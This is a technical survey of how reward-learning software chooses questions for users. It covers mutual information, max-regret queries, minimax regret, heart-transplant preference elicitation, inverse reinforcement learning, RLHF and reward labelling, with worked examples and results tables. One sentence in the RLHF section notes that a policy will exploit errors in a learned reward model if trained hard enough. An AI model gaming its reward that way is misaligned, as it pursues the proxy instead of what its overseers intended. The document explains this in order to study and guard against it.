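This is largest when p = 1/2. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the same movement twice gets the highest score, because the user picks each copy half the time. The rule had worked only because the optimisation software usually returned other questions. Even those can be very hard to answer. A robot that is unsure whether to reach for a plate at 0 or 10 metres per second might ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

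Bıyık and colleagues recommend mutual information instead, which measures uncertainty in bits (one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss). The score of a question is

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the weights were known

A question comparing two identical movements scores 1 − 1 = 0. If half the possible users would certainly pick the first movement and the other half the second, the question scores 1 − 0 = 1. The rule therefore favours questions that people can answer confidently. In tests with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot, participants found these questions easier than the volume removal ones. On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the movements the robot had learned from their answers to these questions.

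Mutual information still gives equal weight to all uncertainty about the reward. Suppose c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.6, and the caregiver answers exactly. In the original handwashing model, the device should prompt if c is below 1. Asking whether c is at least 0.8 gives one bit of information, while asking whether it is at least 1 gives only 0.95 bits. Maximizing mutual information therefore means asking about 0.8, but a yes leaves it unclear whether the device should prompt. If c is known to be between 0.2 and 0.7, asking about 0.45 gives another full bit, although neither answer could change the policy.

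Bıyık and colleagues prove that the software should stop asking when no question would provide enough information to justify asking it. But they measure this threshold in bits, and a bit of information may improve the robot's behaviour a great deal or not at all.

### The two paths with the most to lose

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) choose questions by how much the robot could lose. They sampled 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but many different weights led to the same behaviour, so the errors in the resulting paths took only a few distinct values, even though the car could steer continuously.

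Their method gives each path P a cost, which is the weighted sum of its features. If the robot takes the path that is best for one set of weights, but the user has weights w, the regret is

cost of the robot's path under w / lowest possible cost under w

A ratio of 1 means the robot has lost nothing. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a robot has to cross a workshop. The penalty for a path is its duration in minutes, plus w for every metre through a busy area, where w is between 0 and 4.

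| Path | Minutes | Metres through the busy area | Best if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 10 | below 1 |
| Middle | 16 | 4 | between 1 and 3.5 |
| Long | 30 | 0 | above 3.5 |

If w is 4, the direct path costs 50 and the long one 30, a ratio of 1.67. If w is 0, the long path costs three times as much as the direct one. Wilde and colleagues add the two ratios and choose the pair of paths with the largest sum. The sum is 4.67 for the direct and long paths, 3.1 for direct and middle, and 2.57 for middle and long, so the robot asks whether the user prefers the direct or the long path.

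A user who prefers the direct path must have a w below 2, which rules out the long path. The robot then asks about the direct and middle paths, and either answer settles which path is best. After these two questions, w could still be anywhere in an interval of width 1, but learning more about w would not help with this trip.

Wilde and colleagues also have a version that allows for mistaken answers. It multiplies the sum of the ratios by the probabilities of the two sets of weights. They assume that each answer is right with probability 0.85, so weights that conflict with one answer are about 18% as probable as weights that agree with it. At the end, the robot takes the path that is best for the average weights, rather than the one with the smallest max regret.

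The ratio has two drawbacks. If every path took another 100 minutes, the ratio of the long path to the direct one at w = 0 would be only 1.18, although the user would still lose 20 minutes. Also, because a ratio of 1 means no loss, two likely sets of weights with the same best path still score 2 before the software multiplies by their probabilities. They can therefore outrank two less likely sets whose best paths do badly under each other's weights. Subtracting 1 from each ratio would fix the second problem.

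Wilde and colleagues compared their method of choosing questions with the mutual information rule over ten questions, using simulated users who were more likely to make mistakes when two paths were similar. The path error in the table is the proportion by which the learned path falls short of the best one.

| Task | Path error with regret questions | Path error with information questions | Average chance of a correct answer, regret vs information |
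|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | About equal overall | About equal overall | 94% vs 84% |
| Driving, more features | Close to zero in three-quarters of runs after 8 questions | Median about 0.05 after 10 questions | 96% vs 92% |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | Zero in nearly all runs after 5 questions | Mean still about 0.15 when the median reached zero, after 8 questions | 99% vs 99% |

In the four-feature driving task, the information questions gave more accurate weights but no better driving. With the mobile robot, the two methods learned the weights equally badly, yet the regret questions led to the right path much sooner. This is good evidence that accurate weights aren't necessary for a good path. But the mobile robot had only 5 to 32 precomputed paths to choose from, so a few comparisons could eliminate most of them. The regret method also has to find the best path for any given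 weights, which is difficult in many robot problems.

### Learning only the difference between policies

Users may find some questions easier than comparing two whole paths. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that works with several kinds of question, including ratings of single states. In the paper's example, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes are unknown. There are four kinds of food, but the robot has time for only a few steps, and only two policies could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

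The method first finds the two candidate policies whose difference in expected return is most uncertain, then asks the question that provides the most information about that difference. If the policies have visitation frequencies f and g, the difference is (f − g)·r, so any reward that both policies collect equally often cancels out. The current-solution strategy could waste a question on the cherry because it gives weight to any reward that either policy collects, even when both collect it equally often.

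Suppose one policy collects the apple and the other the corn, and the software's uncertainty about each food is independent, with a variance of 1. The difference between the two policies' values then has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces that variance to 1, while a rating of the cherry leaves it at 2.

Lindner and colleagues considered choosing the questions that reveal most about which policy is best. They rejected this because it requires a probability for every possible policy and would use questions to distinguish policies that are almost equally good. To get a manageable list of candidate policies, they drew reward functions from the current distribution and found a good policy for each.

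One test used simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, the method gave a swimming robot an average regret of 2.4, compared with 13.3 for the mutual information rule and 11.8 for random questions. The method didn't necessarily learn a more accurate reward function overall. In the driving task with four features, its advantage over mutual information was small, which fits what Wilde and colleagues found there. On standard movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions in a few tasks.

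Lindner and colleagues reduce the number of questions, but their method requires a lot of computing. The swimming robot experiment took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods, because the method kept recomputing its candidate policies. They also acknowledge that it might not be the best choice for learning a reward function that has to work in other environments.

### A guarantee for policies that don't exist yet

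The case for learning the reward itself is based on this last limitation. Zilberstein and colleagues wanted to find out what people value in a heart transplant system. The results such a system can achieve depend on the number of donors, the patients, clinical practice and the allocation rules being considered, all of which change. A regret bound for one set of achievable results doesn't generally apply to another, but accurate weights can be used for both.

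A short calculation shows why. Let u be the user's true weights and û the learned ones, both scaled to length 1, with a distance of at most ε between them. Let x* be the best achievable result under u, and x̂ the best under û. Since û rates x̂ at least as highly as x*,

u·x* − u·x̂ ≤ (u − û)·(x* − x̂) ≤ ε × distance between x* and x̂

This holds for any set of achievable results, including those of policies that become available later. With six goals, each on a scale from 0 to 1, two results can be at most 2.45 apart, so an ε of 0.05 limits the loss to about 0.12.

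Minimax regret can provide the same guarantee if the software computes it over every possible result vector of length 1. For weights u, the best such result is u itself, with a value of 1, so choosing û has a regret of 1 − u·û. This equals half the squared distance between u and û, which is why the simulations required a minimax regret as low as 0.00125. Learning the reward therefore amounts to minimising regret over every choice that might come up.

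Zilberstein and colleagues also wanted to learn the weights so that they could combine the views of many people. Knowing a good policy for each person isn't enough to determine which policy is best for the group. Weights can be averaged, and if each person's weights are within ε of the truth, the average is within ε of the true average.

### What people want from heart transplants

Earlier surveys on organ allocation in the United States asked people which of two patient attributes, such as blood type and distance, should count for more. To answer well, participants had to predict how a priority rule would affect thousands of patients. Zilberstein and colleagues asked about the effects directly. In one question, the second option gained 0.7 more years of life per donor heart than the first and led to 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year, but also to 95 fewer transplants within a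 year of listing and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged communities.

Their algorithm has two phases. The first keeps the set of all weights consistent with the answers and finds a central point in it. It then presents two results that are equally good under the central weights but differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. Either answer cuts the set near its centre. This usually works quickly, but the number of questions it needs can't be bounded in advance, so the algorithm moves to the second phase after at most 30.

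The second phase uses the fact that the user's favourite result of length 1 points in the same direction as the user's weights. The software starts with a fine grid of such results, numbering in the millions, and removes those that the earlier answers have ruled out. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a small random sample of the remaining results, and have the user sort it through pairwise comparisons.
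2. Use linear programs to find results outside the sample that cannot be better than the sample's favourite, given the order of the sample.
3. Remove those results. On average, this eliminates at least half of what remains.

When only a few results are left, the user's comparisons identify the best one. For d goals, a first phase of T questions and error-free answers, the expected number of questions is at most

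O(d² · log²(1/ε) · log(d·log(1/ε))) + T

With six goals and an ε of 0.05, the expression inside the O is about 930 (using natural logarithms), before multiplying by the unknown constant. Like the limits for bound queries, this is far too high to predict how many questions people will need. In practice, about 40 questions were enough for the people who finished, while another 22 people gave up.

Participants then answered ten random questions to test the learned weights. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the "too close to call" replies. Allowing a margin of 0.1 in utility raised the overall figure to 91.2%. If people had answered perfectly according to fixed weights, an ε of 0.05 would leave no disagreement larger than about 0.07 between results of length 1, so the remaining 9% suggests that people were inconsistent or that a weighted sum doesn't fully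 describe their values. For the 13 participants who explained some of their answers, the weights predicted 82.3% of the test answers, while language models, which are more flexible and were also given the explanations, predicted at most 79.2%.

On average, participants gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list. Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to train an allocation policy on data from January to March 2019, then simulated its decisions for the rest of that year. They compared it with the current policy, which ranks patients by urgency, blood type, distance and waiting time, and with a greedy policy that always gives the heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years. The last column shows the best result possible with perfect knowledge of future donors and patients.

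| | Current policy | Greedy policy | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within one year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
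| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility relative to perfect foresight | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy is better than the current one on everything except distance. But the greedy policy reaches 0.92 without anyone answering questions, so most of the improvement over 0.66 doesn't depend on the elicited weights. The weights mainly raise the transplant rate for the two disadvantaged groups and slightly reduce years of life. People may well care a great deal about that, but for this set of policies, approximate weights might have been enough.

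The ratios also measure the policies against the learned weights, so they show that the optimisation worked, not that the participants would approve of the result. The participants came from academic communities, and more than half had doctorates. A different group might weigh the goals differently.

### What carries over to a new task

Wilde and colleagues tested how well success on one task predicts success on another. For each of 40 simulated users, they took 200 random estimates of the user's weights, found the best path for each estimate, and measured that path's error in one driving scenario. They created five new scenarios by moving the other car. Path error in the new scenarios had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the original scenario, but only 0.28 with error in the weights.

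The estimates were mostly rough, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the case for learning the weights. Very accurate weights do carry over, since the robot found the best path in every new scenario when the weight error was below 0.01. This error is half of 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights. On this scale, the accuracy Zilberstein and colleagues aimed for corresponds to an error of about 0.0006. But if the user has time for only a few questions, good behaviour on a similar task is more informative than a modest error in the weights.

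Even that advantage depends on the task. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) repeated the comparison with randomly generated scenarios, again using random estimates rather than weights learned from questions. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the quality of the robot's behaviour. The 2023 figures are averages over many users and scenarios.

| Task | Success on another version of the task | Accuracy of the weights |
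|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features (2020) | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Driving, more features (2020) | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile robot (2020) | None | None |
| Navigating near people (2023) | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Driving, 4 features (2023) | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Serving drinks (2023) | 0.80 | 0.45 |

In the 2023 driving and navigation tasks, neither measure was reliable, and the two performed similarly. The mobile robot is the clearest example of what can go wrong, because each of its weights describes a particular area of the building, so a trip through one part reveals nothing about areas elsewhere. Speed and distance from other cars, by contrast, matter in every driving scenario.

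One of their examples shows how both measures can mislead. A user cares equally about short paths and smooth ones, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally accurate, but on one trip, planning with the first loses 0.08 and planning with the second loses 0.52. When the destination changes, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large even when the learned weights point in almost exactly the right direction. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for the heart transplant weights, which multiplies ε by the distance between two results. Scales from 0 to 1 limit that distance, but a feature such as path length may have no upper limit.

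Similar problems arise with more complex reward models. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that a learned reward can fail to train a new policy from scratch. Testing the policy trained alongside the reward may not reveal this failure, so a good policy is weak evidence that the software has learned what the user wants. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri et al. (2025) prove that a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic datasets still allow high regret.

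### Asking again, or planning ahead

When the task changes, the guarantee from regret-based elicitation no longer holds, but the user's answers are still useful. The feasible reward set R describes the user, so it remains valid as long as the rewards refer to the same things. The software can recompute minimax regret with the new transition probabilities and continue asking questions. In the handwashing example, asking whether the penalty for a prompt exceeds 0.5 brings minimax regret back to zero.

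Similarly, the delivery robot originally had no reason to ask about delivery C, because B was always better. Suppose A and B are no longer available, and the robot must either deliver C, which is worth between −20 and 0, or return the parcel, which is worth exactly −10. Its earlier questions about A are now useless, and the best it can do is toss a coin, with a max regret of 5. Asking whether C is worth at least −10 would tell it which option is better. The halve-largest-gap strategy would have asked this question in the original problem, where the answer didn't help.

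Asking only when necessary makes sense for a caregiver who is there every day, but it doesn't work for a survey whose participants have gone home, or when a decision has to follow the change immediately. In such cases, the user has to answer some questions before anyone knows which will matter.

The software can still avoid asking about everything if its designers have some idea of the future tasks. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer define what it means for two reward functions to agree, for example that they rank a set of movements in the same order. The software then asks the question that is expected to bring the remaining reward functions closest to agreement. The movements to be ranked can come from the setting where the robot will work, even if the questions compare movements from a simulator.

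In experiments that included an assistive robot and a language task, this approach did up to 85% better than mutual information at learning rewards that carry over to a new setting. One definition of agreement was a distance between reward functions taken from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which showed that a small distance from the true reward predicts low regret.

Minimax regret could use the same idea by taking the largest regret over a list of expected tasks. For the handwashing device, the list might include tasks in which prompts work three-quarters, half and a quarter of the time. If prompts work only a quarter of the time, they are no better than waiting, so the device should wait whatever the penalty for prompting. The caregiver would then only need to say in advance whether the penalty for a prompt is more than 0.5.

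## How does this relate to learning rewards in reinforcement learning?

A caregiver who doesn't want to answer questions about rewards could instead show the handwashing device what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such demonstrations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models, fits a reward model to people's judgements, usually comparisons of two outputs, and then trains a policy on it. Like regret-based elicitation, both are meant for problems where nobody can write down r. The three methods differ mainly in how they treat the rewards that the human's input leaves undecided.

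### Demonstrations as constraints

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, demonstrations can also narrow down R, because an optimal user's policy f satisfies r·f ≥ r·g for every other policy g. An MDP with ten states and five actions has nearly ten million of these inequalities, but most are redundant. If changing the action in a single state never improves the user's policy, no other change does either. So 40 linear inequalities are enough, one for each action the user didn't choose in each state.

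Suppose a caregiver always prompts in the two-state handwashing model. Let p be the reward for a prompt, w the reward for a minute of waiting and d the reward for a finished minute. Always prompting is worth 1.25p + 3.75d, while waiting once and prompting from then on is worth w + 0.75p + 3.25d. If the caregiver acts optimally, always prompting is worth at least as much, which simplifies to

p + d ≥ 2w

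With w = 0, d = 1 and p = −c, this means c is at most 1. Without those fixed values, the inequality rules out much less. It even holds when all three rewards are zero, since every policy is then optimal. Researchers call this problem partial identifiability. Many reward functions fit the data, and more data of the same kind may not narrow them down.

The reward function matters when the device faces a situation that the caregiver hasn't shown it; otherwise, the device could just copy the caregiver. Suppose an expert has limited c to between 0.2 and 1.5, and the demonstration lowers the upper limit to 1. Then the dementia progresses until a prompt works only half the time, so prompting is better than waiting only if c is below 0.5. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward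 function from the feasible set and plan as if it were the true one. A method that picked c = 0.2 would keep prompting and lose 0.83 if c is really 1. The minimax regret policy mixes prompting with waiting and loses at most 0.31.

Some imitation methods guard against the worst reward function in a set. Lazzati and Metelli point out that these methods minimise the largest amount by which the policy could fall short of the demonstrator. Regret-based elicitation instead compares the policy with the best one available, which is a stricter standard if the demonstrator makes mistakes.

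Demonstrators make mistakes, and assuming less about them gives a weaker constraint. If we assume only that the caregiver's policy is within 0.5 of optimal in the original model, c could be as high as 1.4. Copying the caregiver could then lose 0.5, while the minimax regret policy loses at most 0.33.

The demonstrator may also still be learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees a learner's actions but not the rewards. They first assume only that the learner's average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An observer who copies the learner's most recent action in each state then loses little more in total than the learner does. But they prove that under this assumption no method can always recover the rewards, because a learner who nearly always takes the best action reveals little about how much worse the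 others are. If the learner instead chooses worse actions with a probability that depends on how much worse they are, the observer can infer these differences from how often the learner chooses each action.

A user can also correct the software instead of demonstrating a whole task. *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) builds directly on Regan and Boutilier's algorithm. The software displays its minimax regret policy, and the user names the best action in some state. The set of reward functions that make this action optimal need not be convex, but the mixed-integer program can handle it with one extra constraint, I(s,a) = 1.

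The experiments used 50 random MDPs with 20 to 50 states and ten rounds of interaction. Bound queries reduced max regret much faster, while advice brought the policy closer to the user's true optimum. This makes sense because naming the best action improves the policy directly but leaves most rewards uncertain. It is puzzling, however, that max regret was sometimes higher with advice than without it, which is impossible if the software computes both exactly for the same starting distribution. The simulated users always knew the best action, which a caregiver might not.

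### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure for language models:

1. Train the model to imitate good responses that people have written.
2. Have it produce pairs of responses to the same prompt, and ask raters which is better.
3. Fit a reward model to the raters' choices.
4. Train the language model to produce responses with a high estimated reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of step 1.

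Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers response y to response z with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. The rewards are fitted to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to every response's reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between rewards.

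The penalty in step 4 is needed because the reward model has errors that a policy will exploit if trained hard enough. It plays a similar role to minimax regret but doesn't depend on which rewards are uncertain. It discourages large changes to the policy even where the reward model is accurate, and allows small ones even where the model may be badly wrong. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, combines steps 3 and 4 by adjusting the language model to fit the comparisons directly.

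| | Regret-based elicitation | Inverse reinforcement learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human input | Answers to questions chosen by the software | Examples of behaviour | Choices between pairs of outputs |
| Assumption about the human | Every answer is true | Behaviour is optimal or close to it | Better outputs win more often, according to a formula |
| Transitions | Known | Known, or estimated from data | Usually left out, with each prompt as a separate one-step problem |
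| Uncertainty about r | A set of reward functions | Often reduced to one function from the set | Usually reduced to the best-fitting reward model |
| Choice of policy | Smallest max regret | Best for the chosen reward function | High estimated reward, minus the penalty |
| Guarantee | A limit on loss for every r in the set | Depends on whether the remaining reward functions agree about the policy | No worst-case limit in the standard procedure |

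These are the usual forms of each method, but there are variations. For example, some versions of inverse reinforcement learning keep a probability distribution over rewards, and some RLHF methods use a set of plausible reward models to choose policies pessimistically.

### When people's comparisons reflect regret

Knox and colleagues use "regret" in a different sense. In their regret preference model, people comparing two short pieces of behaviour tend to prefer the one that departs less from optimal behaviour. The more common assumption is that people compare the total reward within each piece.

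In the original handwashing model with c = 0.5, suppose a caregiver compares a minute with a prompt to a minute of waiting, both starting from the stalled state. The prompt has a reward of −0.5 and the wait 0, so someone who adds up rewards prefers the wait. But prompting is optimal, and waiting a minute loses 0.25 in long-term value, so someone who judges by regret prefers the prompt. Software that assumes people add up rewards would infer from this second choice that prompting has a higher reward than waiting. This is the same confusion between immediate reward and long-term value, but the regret preference model accounts for it when interpreting the answer.

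Regret-based elicitation doesn't assume that users think in terms of regret. One could combine it with the regret preference model by using that model to interpret users' comparisons, then choosing the policy by minimax regret. The calculation would be harder because the optimal value isn't linear in the reward r, and the set of feasible rewards R might no longer be convex.

### One framework for different kinds of feedback

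Lazzati and Metelli treat all feedback as a statement that the true reward function belongs to some set. Several pieces of feedback together leave the overlap of their sets, which is the feasible reward set R. In the original handwashing model, with rewards of 0 for waiting and 1 for a finished minute, different kinds of feedback give different limits on the cost of a prompt:

| Feedback | What it implies |
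|---|---|
| "A prompt is no worse than −1" | c ≤ 1 |
| The caregiver always prompts and is optimal | c ≤ 1 |
| The caregiver always prompts and is within 0.5 of optimal | c ≤ 1.4 |
| The caregiver prefers a prompt that saves one minute | c ≤ 0.8 |
| The caregiver prefers that prompt exactly 60% of the time, under Bradley–Terry | c ≈ 0.39 |

The last row gives the most precise result even though the answers are inconsistent. Under Bradley–Terry, the size of the difference in reward can be worked out from how often each answer is given, whereas a consistent preference shows only the direction of the difference. But this requires asking the same question many times, and the result depends entirely on the formula being right.

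The framework also describes each application of the reward by a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad it is to choose x when the true reward function is r. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the x with the smallest worst-case loss over R, and they call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback. If x is a policy and L is its shortfall against the best policy, this is minimax regret. If x is a reward function and L is its distance from r, the goal is to learn the reward accurately.

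The paper cites nothing by Regan or Boutilier, so it seems to have arrived at similar ideas independently. Its framework is more general than theirs, but its algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the narrower problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another. In a small driving example, after six pieces of feedback, the difference between two policies could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate was the midpoint, 0.20, which could be off by at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could have led to an error as large as 1.64.

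An earlier approach asked only whether all the feasible reward functions lead to the same decision. Lazzati and Metelli show why the size of the disagreement matters. Suppose action A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 under one reward function, while A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 1 under another. The two disagree about the best action, but A never loses more than 0.1. (The paper suggests that an equal mixture of A and B would be better still. It would in fact lose 0.5 under the first reward function. The best mixture takes A with probability 10/11 and loses at most 0.09.)

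They also find that the safest reward function to plan with may be one that the feedback has ruled out. In the example where north is worth x, south is worth 10 − x and town is worth 4, town is never the best destination. But if the robot must commit to one destination, town has the smallest max regret, at 6, compared with 10 for north and south. A method that picks a reward function from R and plans for it will never choose town.

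Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing new feedback by its worst-case information gain, the reduction in uninformativeness after the least helpful answer. With minimax regret as the loss, this is the worst-case rule that Wang and Boutilier tested in 2003. The rule works well in the delivery problem, where it leads to asking whether A is better than B, but it stalled in Wang and Boutilier's simulated auctions. Lazzati and Metelli give no experiments with it. It may be more useful in their own example of choosing between demonstrations in two different environments, because a whole demonstration is less likely than a yes or no to leave the worst case unchanged.

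### Which rewards are worth labelling?

In some reinforcement learning problems, the software has a large record of past behaviour but few rewards. A drug discovery program, for example, can generate millions of molecules, but testing each one is expensive. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) ask which states to label with rewards if the budget covers only some of them.

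Their learner fills in every missing reward with zero, which can lead it to choose the worse option. For example, if delivery A is worth 2, B is worth 5 and only A has a label, the robot delivers A. An imprecise-reward MDP would keep B's range of 4 to 6, so the robot would deliver B.

Trying every set of labels is impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten states out of 100. Adding the most useful state one at a time takes only 955 trials, and Chaudhari and colleagues found that this was often close to optimal. However, each trial requires someone to report how well the resulting policy performs. Their other rules avoid this by using only the recorded data. One labels the states that occur most often, and another, called guided sampling, also favours states that lead directly to the one with the highest current value. The most useful rewards were along optimal paths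 and on the routes back to them after a mistake.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) develops this work into a method called SURE, which keeps the labels and fits a reward model to them. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the model's uncertainty about each state and action, σ(s,a), is smaller when the labelled examples have similar features. SURE plans with a pessimistic estimate of the reward, r̃(s,a). With high probability, the true reward lies between r̃(s,a) and r̃(s,a) + 2ασ(s,a), where α scales the width of the range.

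To see which uncertainty matters, let f be the learned policy's visitation frequencies and f* those of the truly optimal policy. The loss splits into three parts:

r·f* − r·f = (r − r̃)·f* + (r̃·f* − r̃·f) − (r − r̃)·f

The last part can only reduce the loss, because r̃ is never above r. The middle part is at most some amount E, which reflects the limits of the recorded data and which no label can change. That leaves the gap between r and r̃ along the optimal policy's path:

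loss ≤ E + Σ f*(s,a) · 2ασ(s,a)

The published bound replaces this sum with a slightly larger expression, 2α/(1 − γ) times the square root of the average σ² over the optimal policy's visits. It assumes the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in the features.

The result closely resembles the current-solution strategy, which weights uncertainty by the visits of both the current policy and the witness policy. SURE counts only the optimal policy's visits, because planning with pessimistic rewards removes the other term. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss Regan and Boutilier's work, so this too is best treated as a parallel.

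But nobody knows the optimal policy before knowing the rewards. Regan and Boutilier can use the witness policy, while SURE estimates where a good policy would go:

1. Fit the reward model to the labels so far, learn a policy, and estimate the value of every recorded state and action.
2. Take those with the highest values as targets.
3. For each unlabelled candidate, estimate how much the current policy would visit places similar to the targets after starting there. This calculation uses successor features, the expected discounted totals of each feature from that point on.
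4. Mix the resulting scores with the frequencies in the recorded data, in case the current values are wrong. Call the result ρ(s,a).
5. Label the candidate with the largest ρ(s,a) · σ² / (1 + σ²), and start again.

Step 3 measures whether a candidate state leads to the targets, but not whether a good policy would reach that state from the usual starting point. A state next to the goal but far from the policy's route can therefore score highly. Such a state may still be useful, given Chaudhari and colleagues' finding about routes back from mistakes.

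Planning with r̃ also resembles maximin, which repeatedly queries B in the delivery problem and never queries A. SURE is partly protected against this because B's σ falls once B has a label, and the mixing in step 4 keeps some weight on A.

The first test used artificial problems with 32 or 48 states that satisfied all the assumptions. SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the performance possible with every reward, while random labelling needed 36 and 132. SURE also matched a rule that needs more computation because it calculates exactly how much each label would reduce the weighted uncertainty. However, the rewards depended on only eight numbers, so 12 well-chosen labels should be enough. Every count in the results is 4 plus a power of two, which suggests that the test compared only a few label budgets and could have missed small differences.

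The next table shows the percentage of states that had to be labeled to reach 95% of full performance on harder tasks, where the software had to learn the features.

| Rule for choosing labels | Medium maze | Large maze | Simulated running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| Information-directed reward learning, adapted | 0.32% | 0.64% | 6.18% |
| Reachability alone | 1.46% | 2.51% | 4.10% |
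| Uncertainty alone | 1.96% | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Guided sampling, adapted from the 2025 work | 1.74% | 3.28% | 6.64% |
| Random | 2.25% | 2.88% | 7.06% |

This strongly supports combining uncertainty with visits, since either one alone did much worse. But the advantage depends on how good the policy has to be. To reach 80% of full performance on the running robot, SURE needed 0.30% and random labelling needed 0.36%.

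These small percentages still amount to many labels. The medium maze has about two million recorded steps, so 0.20% is roughly 4,000 labels, and the running robot needed about 1,400. A caregiver can't supply that many, though a simulator can. Each label is also an exact number rather than a yes or no. The bound guides the choice of labels, but the software can't calculate it without knowing f*, so it can't show the user how much the current policy might lose.

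### Choosing questions in RLHF

Researchers have several ways to choose comparisons for RLHF. Liu and colleagues describe methods from the statistics of experimental design. If the reward is linear in the features of a response, a comparison contributes information in proportion to

p(1 − p) · (difference in features)²

where p is the predicted probability that the rater picks the first response. With many features, the squared difference becomes a matrix, and a common rule, D-optimality, chooses the batch of comparisons that maximises the determinant of the total. This roughly minimises the volume of the region in which the true weights could lie. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.05 when one response has a 95% chance of winning. Two identical responses contribute nothing, since their features don't differ.

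Other rules select the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain, or the pair with the largest expected information gain. Some methods also choose the rater, because raters differ in reliability and may know more about some topics than others. All these rules are meant to make the reward model accurate. Unlike Wilde and colleagues' work on robots, they don't account for how much reward the final policy could lose.

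Computing exact minimax regret isn't currently feasible for a large language model, partly because there are too many possible responses. The mixed-integer program needs a yes-or-no variable for every action, which here means every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10^470 responses of 100 pieces each.

The reward model is usually a neural network, so a comparison doesn't translate into a linear constraint on its parameters. Developers could make the reward linear again by freezing the network and fitting only its last layer. But πWitness already took 22 hours with only eight reward parameters, and the last layer would have many more. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, feeds 768 features into that layer, and GPT-3 feeds in 12,288.

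If every rater's answer might be wrong, max regret never falls. Treating the answers as exact is no better when raters disagree. If one rater prefers response A and another prefers response B, the only reward functions consistent with both answers rate the two responses equally.

Choosing questions by information gain can be worse than choosing them at random when there are many features. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) simulated 30 users of assistive robots. The software had to learn what effects each robot setting has on a user, such as energy use, and which effects the user prefers. With eight kinds of effect, random questions took 958 trials to predict preferences with 10% error, and questions chosen by information gain took 563. This advantage disappeared as the number of effects grew, and at the highest number tested, information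 gain needed more questions than random choice.

Park and Collins suggest that in high dimensions the rule tends to pick regions with little data, where plausible reward functions disagree only because each extrapolates differently. Their own method chooses the trial expected to most reduce uncertainty across other settings near the boundary between what the user likes more and less. It took 413 trials with eight effects and kept its advantage as the number of effects grew.

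The result may not apply directly to language models. The mutual information rule had to rely on predicted effects, so the user didn't always judge the comparison the software had selected. With language models, the rater sees the actual responses. More prediction errors also didn't necessarily mean a worse policy. After 1,000 questions with eight effects, the two methods chose about equally good settings when every setting was available, but Park and Collins's method did better when they reused the learned rewards under 210 different restrictions on the settings.
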